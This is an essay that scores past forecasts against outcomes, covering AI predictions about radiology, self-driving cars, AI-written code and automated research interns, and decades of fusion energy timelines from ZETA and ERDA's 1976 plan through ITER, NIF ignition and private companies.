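At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", as quoted in The New Republic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, notes that Hinton allowed ten years at most. The deadlines were therefore 2021 and late 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

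The advice was bad. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and average pay that year was $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the source. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time. Regulators may also require new approval for a retrained model, and insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because a single fault could harm many patients.

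The prediction about diagnosis is closer to being right. Some AI tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not, so radiologists still have to check each decision. Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction, but in 2016 he had called the five-year timing obvious.

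Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, said in a talk in March 2015 that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was more of a target than a forecast, and the team missed it. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public only in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In March 2016 Urmson told another audience that the technology might be three years away or thirty, and that it was "a bit of both", because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. The range was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong, but he was largely right about the order, as the service started in suburban Arizona.

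Elon Musk made more specific forecasts. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch", and in April 2019 he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla made no such drive in 2017 and had no robotaxis in 2020. It began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. Musk had warned in 2019 that some regulators might withhold approval, but the main obstacle was that Tesla's cars still needed a person watching them.

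### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Amodei said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which set a deadline of September 2025. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant or whether throwaway scripts count, and whether his forecasts came true depends heavily on both.

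| Code counted | Period | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, outside estimate | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Code at several hundred companies | Last quarter of 2025 | 24% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, company figure | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code at several hundred companies | Second quarter of 2026 | About 52% |

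The GitHub figure comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), for which Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* gives the figure's date. The company averages come from DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026). DX sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, and its customers may not be typical. In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), DX explains that programmers report the shares themselves, and that it treats their answers as estimates of how much work they hand over to AI rather than counts of lines.

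Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted Amodei's forecast generously, considering only his own company, and still judged it probably false in the autumn of 2025. AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) on a minority of teams and perhaps 50% across the company. Amodei had by then told an interviewer that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and when the interviewer checked, he answered "on many teams". Redwood Research thought a fair version of the forecast would come true after 9 to 15 months rather than 3 to 6.

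That estimate now looks about right or slightly early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. It adds that leaders who say "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research reads the original words as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But someone who responded to the failure by expecting little change would have made a larger mistake, because AI wrote less than 5% of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025.

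The forecast was much further off for programmers in general. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), by a blogger who had expected the prediction to look laughable after a year, says that AI might well have been writing 90% of all lines by March 2026. The DX figures for that quarter are 27% or 34%, depending on the publication, though lines and workload are different measures. On 1 December 2026, Amplifying (2026) found visible signs of an AI agent in 17.8% of 1,990 recent proposed code changes on public GitHub. Many AI-written changes carry no such sign, so the true share is probably higher.

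Even the correct percentage of code written by AI would be a poor measure of value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that hardly anyone needs. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Most retellings of Amodei's forecast leave out his statement, in the same answer, that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and decide on the design.

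### The research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He also wrote that the company might "totally fail". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

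The company reported that its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent is a program that carries out a series of steps on its own). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

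Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. This is fair, and a forecaster who controls the definition has an advantage that Musk and Hinton lacked. But it seems right to count the goal as met. Human interns also work on well-defined tasks and need help, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. There is also evidence from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and the scoring method,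 and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### Two forecasts that are still open

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has given nearly the same date for human-level AI since before the company existed. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his forecast, a log-normal distribution (which has a long tail of late dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. If the distribution starts on the day he wrote, its median is about the beginning of 2027. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. The forecast has held up better than almost any other of its age, but people will probably argue over whether it has come true. By late 2026 AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

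Unlike most company leaders, Amodei gave a probability for his forecast. He had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" that within two to four years of March 2025, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer.

### What surveys of AI researchers got wrong

Legg's date was early by the standards of his colleagues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. Later surveys used more demanding definitions, and the median was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2019 and 2022 surveys. A year later it fell to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Because these forecasts are about a whole field and most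 respondents don't lead a research agenda, the surveys test whether optimism is widespread among people who know the technology well.

The 2016 survey is the most useful because it asked about specific abilities. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 machine learning researchers when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. In 2023 Levermore (2023) judged that ten had been reached by then, against about nine that the researchers had expected. His table allows a more detailed count:

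- Eight milestones had median dates that had already passed. AI had reached four and missed four.
- Twenty-four had later median dates. AI had already reached six of them.

The four missed milestones were winning at StarCraft 2, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. The six reached early included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, and answering open-ended questions. As a group, the researchers were about right, but they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language and code.

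Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21. That is better than forecasting 50% every time, but someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. The score also worsened when he made every forecast 1.5 times slower or faster. He rounded many probabilities down and had to judge several outcomes himself, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

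Forecasts about mathematics have since been wrong by far larger margins. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, after a median of 33.8 years, or around 2050. In November 2025, about 24 years earlier than forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. In 2023, after ChatGPT, researchers still expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. About three years later, in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

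So at least seven of the 32 milestones from 2016 arrived before their median forecast dates. An eighth is arguable. The researchers expected that around 2059 AI would routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish. AI was proving such theorems by late 2026, but the milestone also required it to come up with the theorems, and people had usually posed the questions.

Small differences in these medians mean little, because the answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date changed from 2047 to 2116. But wording can hardly explain why the Putnam result came about 24 years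 early, or why researchers expected to wait 27 years for a proof that took about three.

### Models, professions and markets

The record may be mixed because agenda-holders are better at forecasting what a model will be able to do than when it will change a profession or a market. The forecasts whose dates have passed offer some support for this.

| Forecast | Deadline | What the technology could do by then | Profession or market by then |
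|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, radiology | 2021 | Detect some single conditions well | No sign of replacement |
| Urmson, driving licences | Late 2019 | Drive alone in a small area | Almost unchanged |
| Musk, robotaxis | End of 2020 | Drive only under supervision | No Tesla robotaxis |
| Amodei, 90% of code | September 2025 | Write about half of Anthropic's merged code | About a quarter at DX's companies |
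| Altman, research intern | September 2026 | Do defined tasks with human help | No forecast |

AI capabilities were easier to forecast than markets. In radiology and programming, forecasts of what AI could do were more accurate than forecasts of the wider change it would bring. The scaling forecasts, which were only about models, were the most accurate. But capabilities were still hard to forecast. Musk was wrong about what his cars could do, and Hinton's five years were too short even for image analysis.

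The type of task probably matters at least as much. A computer can check a proof, and tests can catch many errors in a program, so a model can fail repeatedly and still be useful. A driver or a radiologist has to be right nearly every time, including in rare situations, and an impressive demonstration provides little evidence about those. The successful forecasts were also easier because the OpenAI researchers were extending a curve they had already measured, and Altman was forecasting his own company's work less than a year ahead.

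The forecast about radiologists also required knowing what radiologists do, which no neural network researcher had reason to study. Gans and his co-authors did study it, and in their book *Prediction Machines* they listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and deciding when to overrule the machine. They thought Hinton might well be right about the images, but saw that his advice didn't follow from this.

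## Fusion energy

Because physicists have been forecasting fusion power stations since the 1950s, many more of their deadlines have passed than those of AI companies. By late 2026 no fusion plant had supplied electricity to a grid. That doesn't make every forecast wrong, since many depended on funding that never came and people use "fusion" for several different achievements.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees before enough of them collide hard enough to join. At that temperature it is a *plasma*, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. The plasma also has to be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it has to keep its heat long enough, a period physicists call the confinement time. Density and confinement time can compensate for each other, so there are two main approaches.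 Magnetic machines hold a very thin plasma for seconds or longer, while lasers crush a pellet of fuel so hard that it burns in less than a billionth of a second. Both usually burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that mixture is the easiest to ignite.

*Scientific gain*, or Q, is the fusion energy produced divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. It leaves out the electricity that the lasers or magnets waste and the losses in turning heat into electricity, so a device with a Q above 1 can still use more electricity than it could generate. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser in California, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 1.5, but the laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for US legislators, Rowberg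 (2000) says a magnetic power plant needs a Q above 10.

### ZETA and Rose

In January 1958 John Cockcroft, head of Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved controlled fusion. ZETA was giving off neutrons, which fusion produces. ITER's *Sixty years ago* recounts that when reporters pressed him on whether the neutrons came from fusion, Cockcroft said he was "90 percent certain". The next morning's *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!" The hopes lasted only a few months, according to ITER's *Back to the future*. *Time* reported that Harwell had traced the neutrons to fast atoms hitting slow ones, as American officials had suggested, and not to fuel that was hot throughout.

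A claim made with 90% confidence that proves false has a squared error of 0.81. Cockcroft was judging an experiment his own laboratory had already run, which should have been easier than forecasting a power station.

David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, was more careful in February 1968. He said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might then take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints the original report, headlined "Power within 30 years". The headline left out the time before full-scale development, which brings Rose's estimate to as much as 35 years. That longer period ended in 2003 without a fusion plant.

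### The five paths of 1976

ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is a much more detailed forecast. ERDA was then the US government's energy research agency. Its planners, led by Stephen Dean and with suggestions from Rose and dozens of other scientists, knew that others would decide how much to spend. They therefore described five funding paths, called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration reactor. They defined this reactor as a plant that produced power reliably at a competitive cost and that companies could easily develop into a commercial design.

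| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | "might never be built" | Not given |
| II | Slow growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Ample but limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Money only a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

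Path III was the reference case. Path II had smaller annual budgets but would have cost more in total, because the government would have paid staff and run laboratories for several more years. The planners concentrated on the *tokamak*, a ring-shaped magnetic machine of Soviet design. On path III, they expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if research results were very good and in 2005 if they were poor.

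The government chose a slower pace than path III. In 1976 officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010, and the responsible committee called this delay "unacceptable". A 1980 law set 2000 as the target date for the reactor, but Congress never provided the money to meet it.

According to Rowberg's funding tables, path III required $755 million in 1982 and $879 million in 1988, but Congress provided about $322 million and $190 million (all in 1978 dollars). From 1978 to 1998 Congress provided about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the cost of path III. Spending was slightly ahead of path II in 1978 and 1979, but then fell behind and never caught up. By 1998 it had reached about two-fifths of what even path II required.

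The forecast of a reactor in 1998 was therefore never tested, and neither were the forecasts for paths II, IV and V. Actual funding was closest to path I. The forecast for that path, that a reactor "might never be built", has held up so far, although it is hard to prove wrong. It would be unfair to count the plan as a failed prediction for 1998, as people often do with fusion forecasts, but also wrong to conclude that the planners would have succeeded with the money.

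Congress funded part of the plan, which gives some evidence of what more money would have achieved. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was due to start in mid-1981 and started modestly late, in December 1982. Researchers thought it might produce as much fusion power as its heating consumed (a Q of 1). It did not burn deuterium and tritium until 1993, and its Q reached only about 0.3. By 2000 the best result from any tokamak was about 0.6. The planners had allowed only seven extra years for poor results, which now looks like too little, even with full funding. They had also assumed that engineers would solve the problems of reactor materials and tritium supply in parallel. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026), Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory said that materials were still the biggest obstacle and that nobody had demonstrated tritium recycling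 at the rate a plant needs. Research on those problems also lacked money for decades, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Inadequate funding remains a popular explanation for fusion's delays. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that it had "crippled" the practical use of fusion. He may be right, but researchers can use the same explanation for almost any delay. Forecasting fusion's arrival in 1976 required predicting how much money Congress would provide as well as how plasma physics would progress, and ERDA's planners gave no probability for any of their funding paths.

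Official target dates for fusion kept moving further away. In 1967 the responsible committee expected researchers to show within 10 or 11 years that fusion was feasible, in line with the government's own target. By the early 1980s officials were telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. The Department of Energy adopted 2025 as its target for commercial fusion in 1990, dropped that date in 1995, and had no target date by 2000. In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, a physicist with 60 years in the field recalls that when the programme was 10 years old the reactor was 10 years away, and that after 20 years it was 20 years away. The physicist adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

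### ITER

ITER, a very large tokamak under construction in France, is a better test of fusion planning because its partners largely provided the money. They include the European Union, the United States, China, Russia and Japan. ITER should produce ten times as much fusion power as is used to heat its plasma (a Q of 10), but it will not generate electricity.

When the ITER partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the machine to produce its first plasma in 2016. In 2010 they moved the date to 2019, and in 2016 they moved it to 2025. Under the plan announced in 2024, research starts in 2034, so the expected wait was still ten years, as it had been in 2006.

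That comparison is a little unfair to ITER, because the plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test in an unfinished machine, whereas the 2034 date is for serious research with much more of the equipment installed. The date for burning deuterium and tritium is more comparable, and it slipped four years, from 2035 in the 2016 plan to 2039 in the 2024 plan. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) quotes a 2006 BBC report in which ITER said that electricity could be on the grid within 30 years, or by 2036, which is three years before ITER is now due to burn deuterium and tritium.

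Much of ITER's delay came from faulty components and the difficulty of coordinating so many partners. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could predict "grind" quite well, and building ITER has been mostly grind. They may have had more familiar kinds of construction in mind, since nobody had built anything like ITER before.

### How much laser energy ignition needs

Laser fusion has received more of the money its plans called for, because the US nuclear weapons programme funded most of the research. Its researchers also had a specific quantity to forecast, the laser energy needed to ignite a fuel pellet. A pellet ignites when its fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to sustain themselves.

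John Nuckolls of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory worked out the main idea behind inertial confinement fusion (ICF), which includes laser fusion, in 1960. A laser or some other source heats a small metal can, called a *hohlraum*, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule inside the can, and the recoil crushes the rest of the fuel. Nuckolls gives his own history of the energy estimates in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF* (2007).

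| When | Laser energy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Several megajoules | High gain, using X-rays |
| 1972 | 1 kilojoule | As much fusion energy as absorbed light, in an ideal case |
| 1970s | 100 to 240 kilojoules | Ignition with the Nova laser as first planned |
| Late 1980s | 10 megajoules | Ignition |
| 1992 | 1 to 2 megajoules | Ignition with NIF |

NIF eventually needed about 2 megajoules, some 2,000 times the smallest estimate of 1 kilojoule. Nuckolls's estimate of several megajoules, one of the earliest, was much closer, though he had hoped for far more fusion energy in return. But it was the 1-kilojoule estimate that helped persuade the government to pay for a big laser.

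That figure came from simulations of a perfectly round drop of fuel with no protective shell, lit directly and perfectly evenly by a laser pulse of ideal shape. Nuckolls writes that the result was very sensitive to instabilities that his group did not fully understand. The same program gave a figure of a megajoule or more for larger, less delicate targets with enough gain for a power plant. The simulations nevertheless gave "a strong impetus" to build Shiva, a 10-kilojoule laser, and to consider a 100-kilojoule laser.

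Insiders disagreed about how fast to proceed. Ray Kidder, who had led Livermore's first laser fusion programme, wanted to go slowly because nobody understood how such intense light would affect matter. Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, supported him at first. Nuckolls and his colleague Lowell Wood replied that only large experiments could settle the question, and that some plasma instabilities might even help the fuel to absorb light. Teller thought the instabilities would probably do harm, and they did, but Nuckolls and Wood were probably right that small experiments would not have settled the question.

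Michael Campbell worked on these lasers from the 1970s and later led the Livermore programme. He reports in *NIF* (Campbell 2020) that fusion yields in preliminary experiments on a smaller laser, Argus, were about one ten-thousandth of what the researchers expected, and that yields on Shiva were still less than one ten-thousandth of the calculated values.

The cause was a reaction between the light and the plasma inside the can. Above a certain intensity, laser light sets off waves in a plasma, which scatter the light and produce very fast electrons. These electrons heat the fuel too early, and hot fuel is hard to compress. Campbell gives the threshold for one such instability as approximately

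I = 4 × 10¹⁷ / (L × λ)

where I is the intensity in watts per square centimetre, L is the length over which the plasma's density changes, and λ is the wavelength of the light, both in micrometres. Around a bare capsule, L was about 100. With light of 1 micrometre, the threshold was therefore 4 × 10¹⁵, and the laser stayed below it. Inside a hohlraum L was about 1,000, so the threshold was ten times lower, and the laser exceeded it. Light of a shorter wavelength raises the threshold, and every large fusion laser has used it since.

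Campbell blames the failure on overconfidence in simulations of conditions that nobody had tested. He also says that the project had too little outside review, its leaders included no experimentalist, and its instruments could not measure what was going wrong. He finds the same faults in Livermore's X-ray laser, part of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme of the 1980s.

The results led the Department of Energy to cancel Nova, which Livermore had planned as an ignition machine. Congress restored it, but with only a tenth to a third of the planned energy (sources differ on the original figure). Its new purpose was to study the physics and make the case for a much larger laser. It did this well, and Campbell lists "Redefined Nova" among projects that successfully controlled their costs. Science News' *Ignition Failed* instead describes Nova as a laser built for ignition that "never came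 close". Both accounts are defensible because they judge Nova by different goals.

The next estimate was too high. In the late 1980s Livermore thought that ignition would take about 10 megajoules, but a laser of that size would have cost billions of dollars, and a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected the plan as too ambitious. By 1992 Livermore had designed targets that ignited in simulations with 1 to 2 megajoules. Experiments on Nova had shown that a hohlraum could reach higher temperatures than before, which justified a smaller laser, even if the smaller budget also played a part in lowering the estimate. The new figure turned out to be about right, with hardly any margin.

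### The missed deadline and the doubtful reviewers

NIF's chief scientist, Lindl, made the case for ignition in a November 2007 prize lecture, *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF and the Countdown to Ignition Experiments* (Lindl, 2007). Lindl reported 10,000 simulations in which 34 properties of the laser pulse and capsule varied at random within their expected ranges. These simulations treated the capsule as a perfect sphere, and 95% of them produced more than 2 megajoules. In 360 more realistic simulations with rough surfaces, about 85% produced more than 1 megajoule, and about two-thirds produced more than 12. Lindl said these runs were meant to estimate "the probability of ignition", and expected the first attempts in 2010.

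The 85% forecast accounted for variations in the laser and the capsule, but it was conditional on the simulated physics being correct. Someone who thought the simulations had only a 50% chance of being right, and expected failure otherwise, should have put the chance of ignition at about 43%. Lindl claimed only "a credible chance" of ignition in NIF's early operations, and he planned 100 to 200 preparatory shots to remove most of the uncertainty.

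NIF's leaders were less cautious once the laser was ready. In 2009 they said they would achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. George Miller, Livermore's director, expected it "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on". At about this time Livermore was projecting yields as high as 80 megajoules, a figure Campbell later cited as a warning against hype. An outside panel had warned of substantial scientific challenges.

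The laser performed as planned, but the capsules collapsed into lopsided blobs, and small bumps grew into spikes that mixed cold material into the hot centre. At the deadline the best result was at most a third of what ignition needed, according to Science News. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the effort for the Department of Energy, said afterwards that everyone had known the simulations extrapolated further than they believed was justified. If so, the public deadline did not reflect that doubt. By 2020 the best yield was about 56 kilojoules, less than a thousandth of the 80 megajoules once projected.

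After the failure, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs NIF for the Department of Energy, changed its goal to finding out by 2015 whether the facility could achieve ignition at all. In May 2016 it published a review and moved that deadline to 2020. The review said that the question was "if" NIF would reach ignition in its current configuration, not when. It found that the computer models did not capture the necessary physics and that no known target design would guarantee success. In AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016), Stephen Bodner said the review had vindicated him. He had predicted in 1995 that instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the even implosions that ignition requires.

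NIF ignited a target in December 2022, with the same basic laser and the same X-ray method. By May 2026 it had done so ten times. The insiders were right that ignition was feasible but expected it ten years too early. The reviewers were right about the simulations but too doubtful about feasibility, though they never said ignition was impossible or gave a probability that could be scored. Bodner had made the stronger claim, and he was wrong. He also had a research agenda of his own, since he had directed a rival laser programme and thought a different kind of laser should replace NIF's.

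Even the date of ignition depends on the definition. Lindl's slides treated a yield of 1 megajoule as well into the ignition region, and NIF passed 1.3 megajoules in August 2021. It met the more familiar test, getting more energy from the target than the laser delivered, 16 months later. Meeting either definition doesn't make NIF a power source, because it fires one to three times a day and a power plant would need about ten shots a second. In 2013 its director for laser fusion energy, Mike Dunne, was still planning a prototype power plant for the end of the 2020s. He told Science News that he never trusted plasma physicists' ability to project the future, but was confident that they would "come through soon".

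### Private companies and their milestones

Private companies have made much bolder forecasts, usually while raising money. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several whose target dates have passed.

| Company | Earlier forecast | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | In 2014: prototype in five years, commercial use within ten | Ended the project |
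| Tri Alpha, now TAE | Working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | Commercial fusion by the early 2030s |
| Helion | Scientific breakeven by 2017, then net electricity as soon as 2024 | Power for Microsoft in 2028 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Test machine in 2025, power plant by 2030 | Test machine in 2027, power plant in the early 2030s |

The newer date for TAE comes from the American Nuclear Society's *Fortune article summarizes nuclear fusion developments*, and the 2030 date for Commonwealth Fusion Systems comes from the society's *Nuclear fusion* (2021). Manheimer chose his quotations to make a point and expects every private fusion company to fail, so we can't use his list to estimate how often such companies miss their dates. Lockheed Martin is the easiest to judge, because it gave two dates, missed both and stopped. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' delay has so far been modest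 by the standards of fusion.

In 2021, Helion said that its next machine, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Polaris did not do so that year. Helion has since described the machine's purpose as demonstrating electricity from fusion, without the word "net".

Producing some electricity from fusion falls far short of producing net electricity. For example, a machine might take 100 units of electricity from the grid for each pulse and return 60, of which 2 come from fusion. It has produced electricity from fusion, but it uses 40 more units than it returns. To produce net electricity, it would have to return more than 100. A company that reaches the easier milestone can announce a success, and a reader who remembers only that Helion forecast electricity from Polaris may think the original forecast came true a little late.

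Rewording a missed milestone can make a poor forecast look good. Suppose a company gives its original milestone a 70% chance and misses it, for a squared error of 0.49. If a scorer later works from the company's website and counts the reworded milestone as a success, the error falls to 0.09. The change need not be dishonest, and the new milestone may be sensible for the project, since engineers learn which intermediate steps are useful. But it is a new forecast, and meeting it doesn't cancel the failure of the old one. The same applies to Nova's new mission and to NIF's change from achieving ignition to finding out whether it was possible. Dean, who had led the 1976 plan, told AIP in 2016 that when a programme misses its goals "there's a scramble to do something to save it".

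Helion's next deadline will be harder to reword, because the company has contracted to sell Microsoft 50 megawatts of electricity in 2028 and Microsoft will know whether it receives it. *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion* (2025), which argues for more government work on laser fusion, predicts that private efforts like Helion's will almost certainly collapse and may damage public programmes when they do. The US government also pays some fusion companies for reaching agreed milestones, and *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026) reviews that programme.

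### Is fusion always thirty years away?

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to test the old joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far away fusion was, and recorded the predicted number of years to a demonstration or commercial plant. They fitted trends to these predictions and concluded that the joke was "proven wrong, technically speaking". By their estimate, the expected wait for fusion was 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023.

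Adding each figure to its year gives less encouraging results. The expected date was about 2012 in 1993, 2031 in 2003, and 2041 in both 2013 and 2023. On these figures, the date slipped by almost three decades between 1993 and 2013 and then stopped slipping. That change matters if it lasts, but so far it covers only one decade.

The straight-line trends are weaker still. Fusion would get one year closer every year if forecasters were accurate, and no closer if the joke were true. Takeda and colleagues found that it got closer by 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial ones. Even at face value, the first slope means that the expected date of a demonstration plant recedes by seven and a half years every decade. Neither slope is statistically significant. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so data with no trend would produce slopes at least this steep about one time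 in five or six. Only the curved trends are significant, and they show expectations getting worse until the early 2000s before improving.

One sentence of the paper also swaps the two slopes, giving 0.43 for the first power plant and 0.25 for commercial plants. The regression table and the sentence after it in the text list them correctly.

A more serious problem is that many of the 45 publications contain no forecast. One from 2006 says that "the joke has long been" that commercial fusion was only fifty years away, and Takeda and colleagues recorded this as a forecast of 50 years. They did the same with a 2011 book that mentioned the idea to dispel it. They argue that authors choose what to quote, so a quotation reflects the author's own view. That is hard to accept for a joke, especially one the author disputes. Of the 26 entries for commercial plants, 11 repeat some version of the joke.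 The study therefore partly measures how the joke changed, from fifty years in the 2000s to thirty in the late 2010s.

Removing those 11 entries gives a steeper slope of about 0.60 years per year, so the jokes did not create the apparent progress. But the 15 remaining entries are too few to establish a trend, with a p-value of about 0.23.

Takeda and colleagues recorded a plan to produce a burning plasma by 2035 as a forecast of a demonstration plant, though a burning plasma generates no electricity. They treated "at least 50 years away" as 50 years, and a statement that most fusion companies expected no grid to run on fusion before the 2030s as 8 years. Both statements give minimum times, so the true expectations were probably longer. Takeda co-founded a fusion company, Kyoto Fusioneering, and so has an interest in the result, but the paper prints the quotations, so readers can check the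 work.

*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) plots a separate collection of forecasts by the year people made them. It shades the region more than 60 years ahead and calls the forecasts there "shot-in-the-dark" projections. The label may describe how people made these forecasts, but it is no reason to expect them to be less accurate than the shorter-range ones, many of which have already failed.

Some of the cautious forecasts in Takeda and colleagues' table have held up so far. In 1989 a committee led by the physicist John Holdren wrote that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. By contrast, a 2016 article in the *Journal of Fusion Energy* said that commercial fusion electricity was probably still ten years away, which would be 2026.

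## AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of their work concerns future systems whose actions people won't be able to check directly and whose mistakes may be irreversible.

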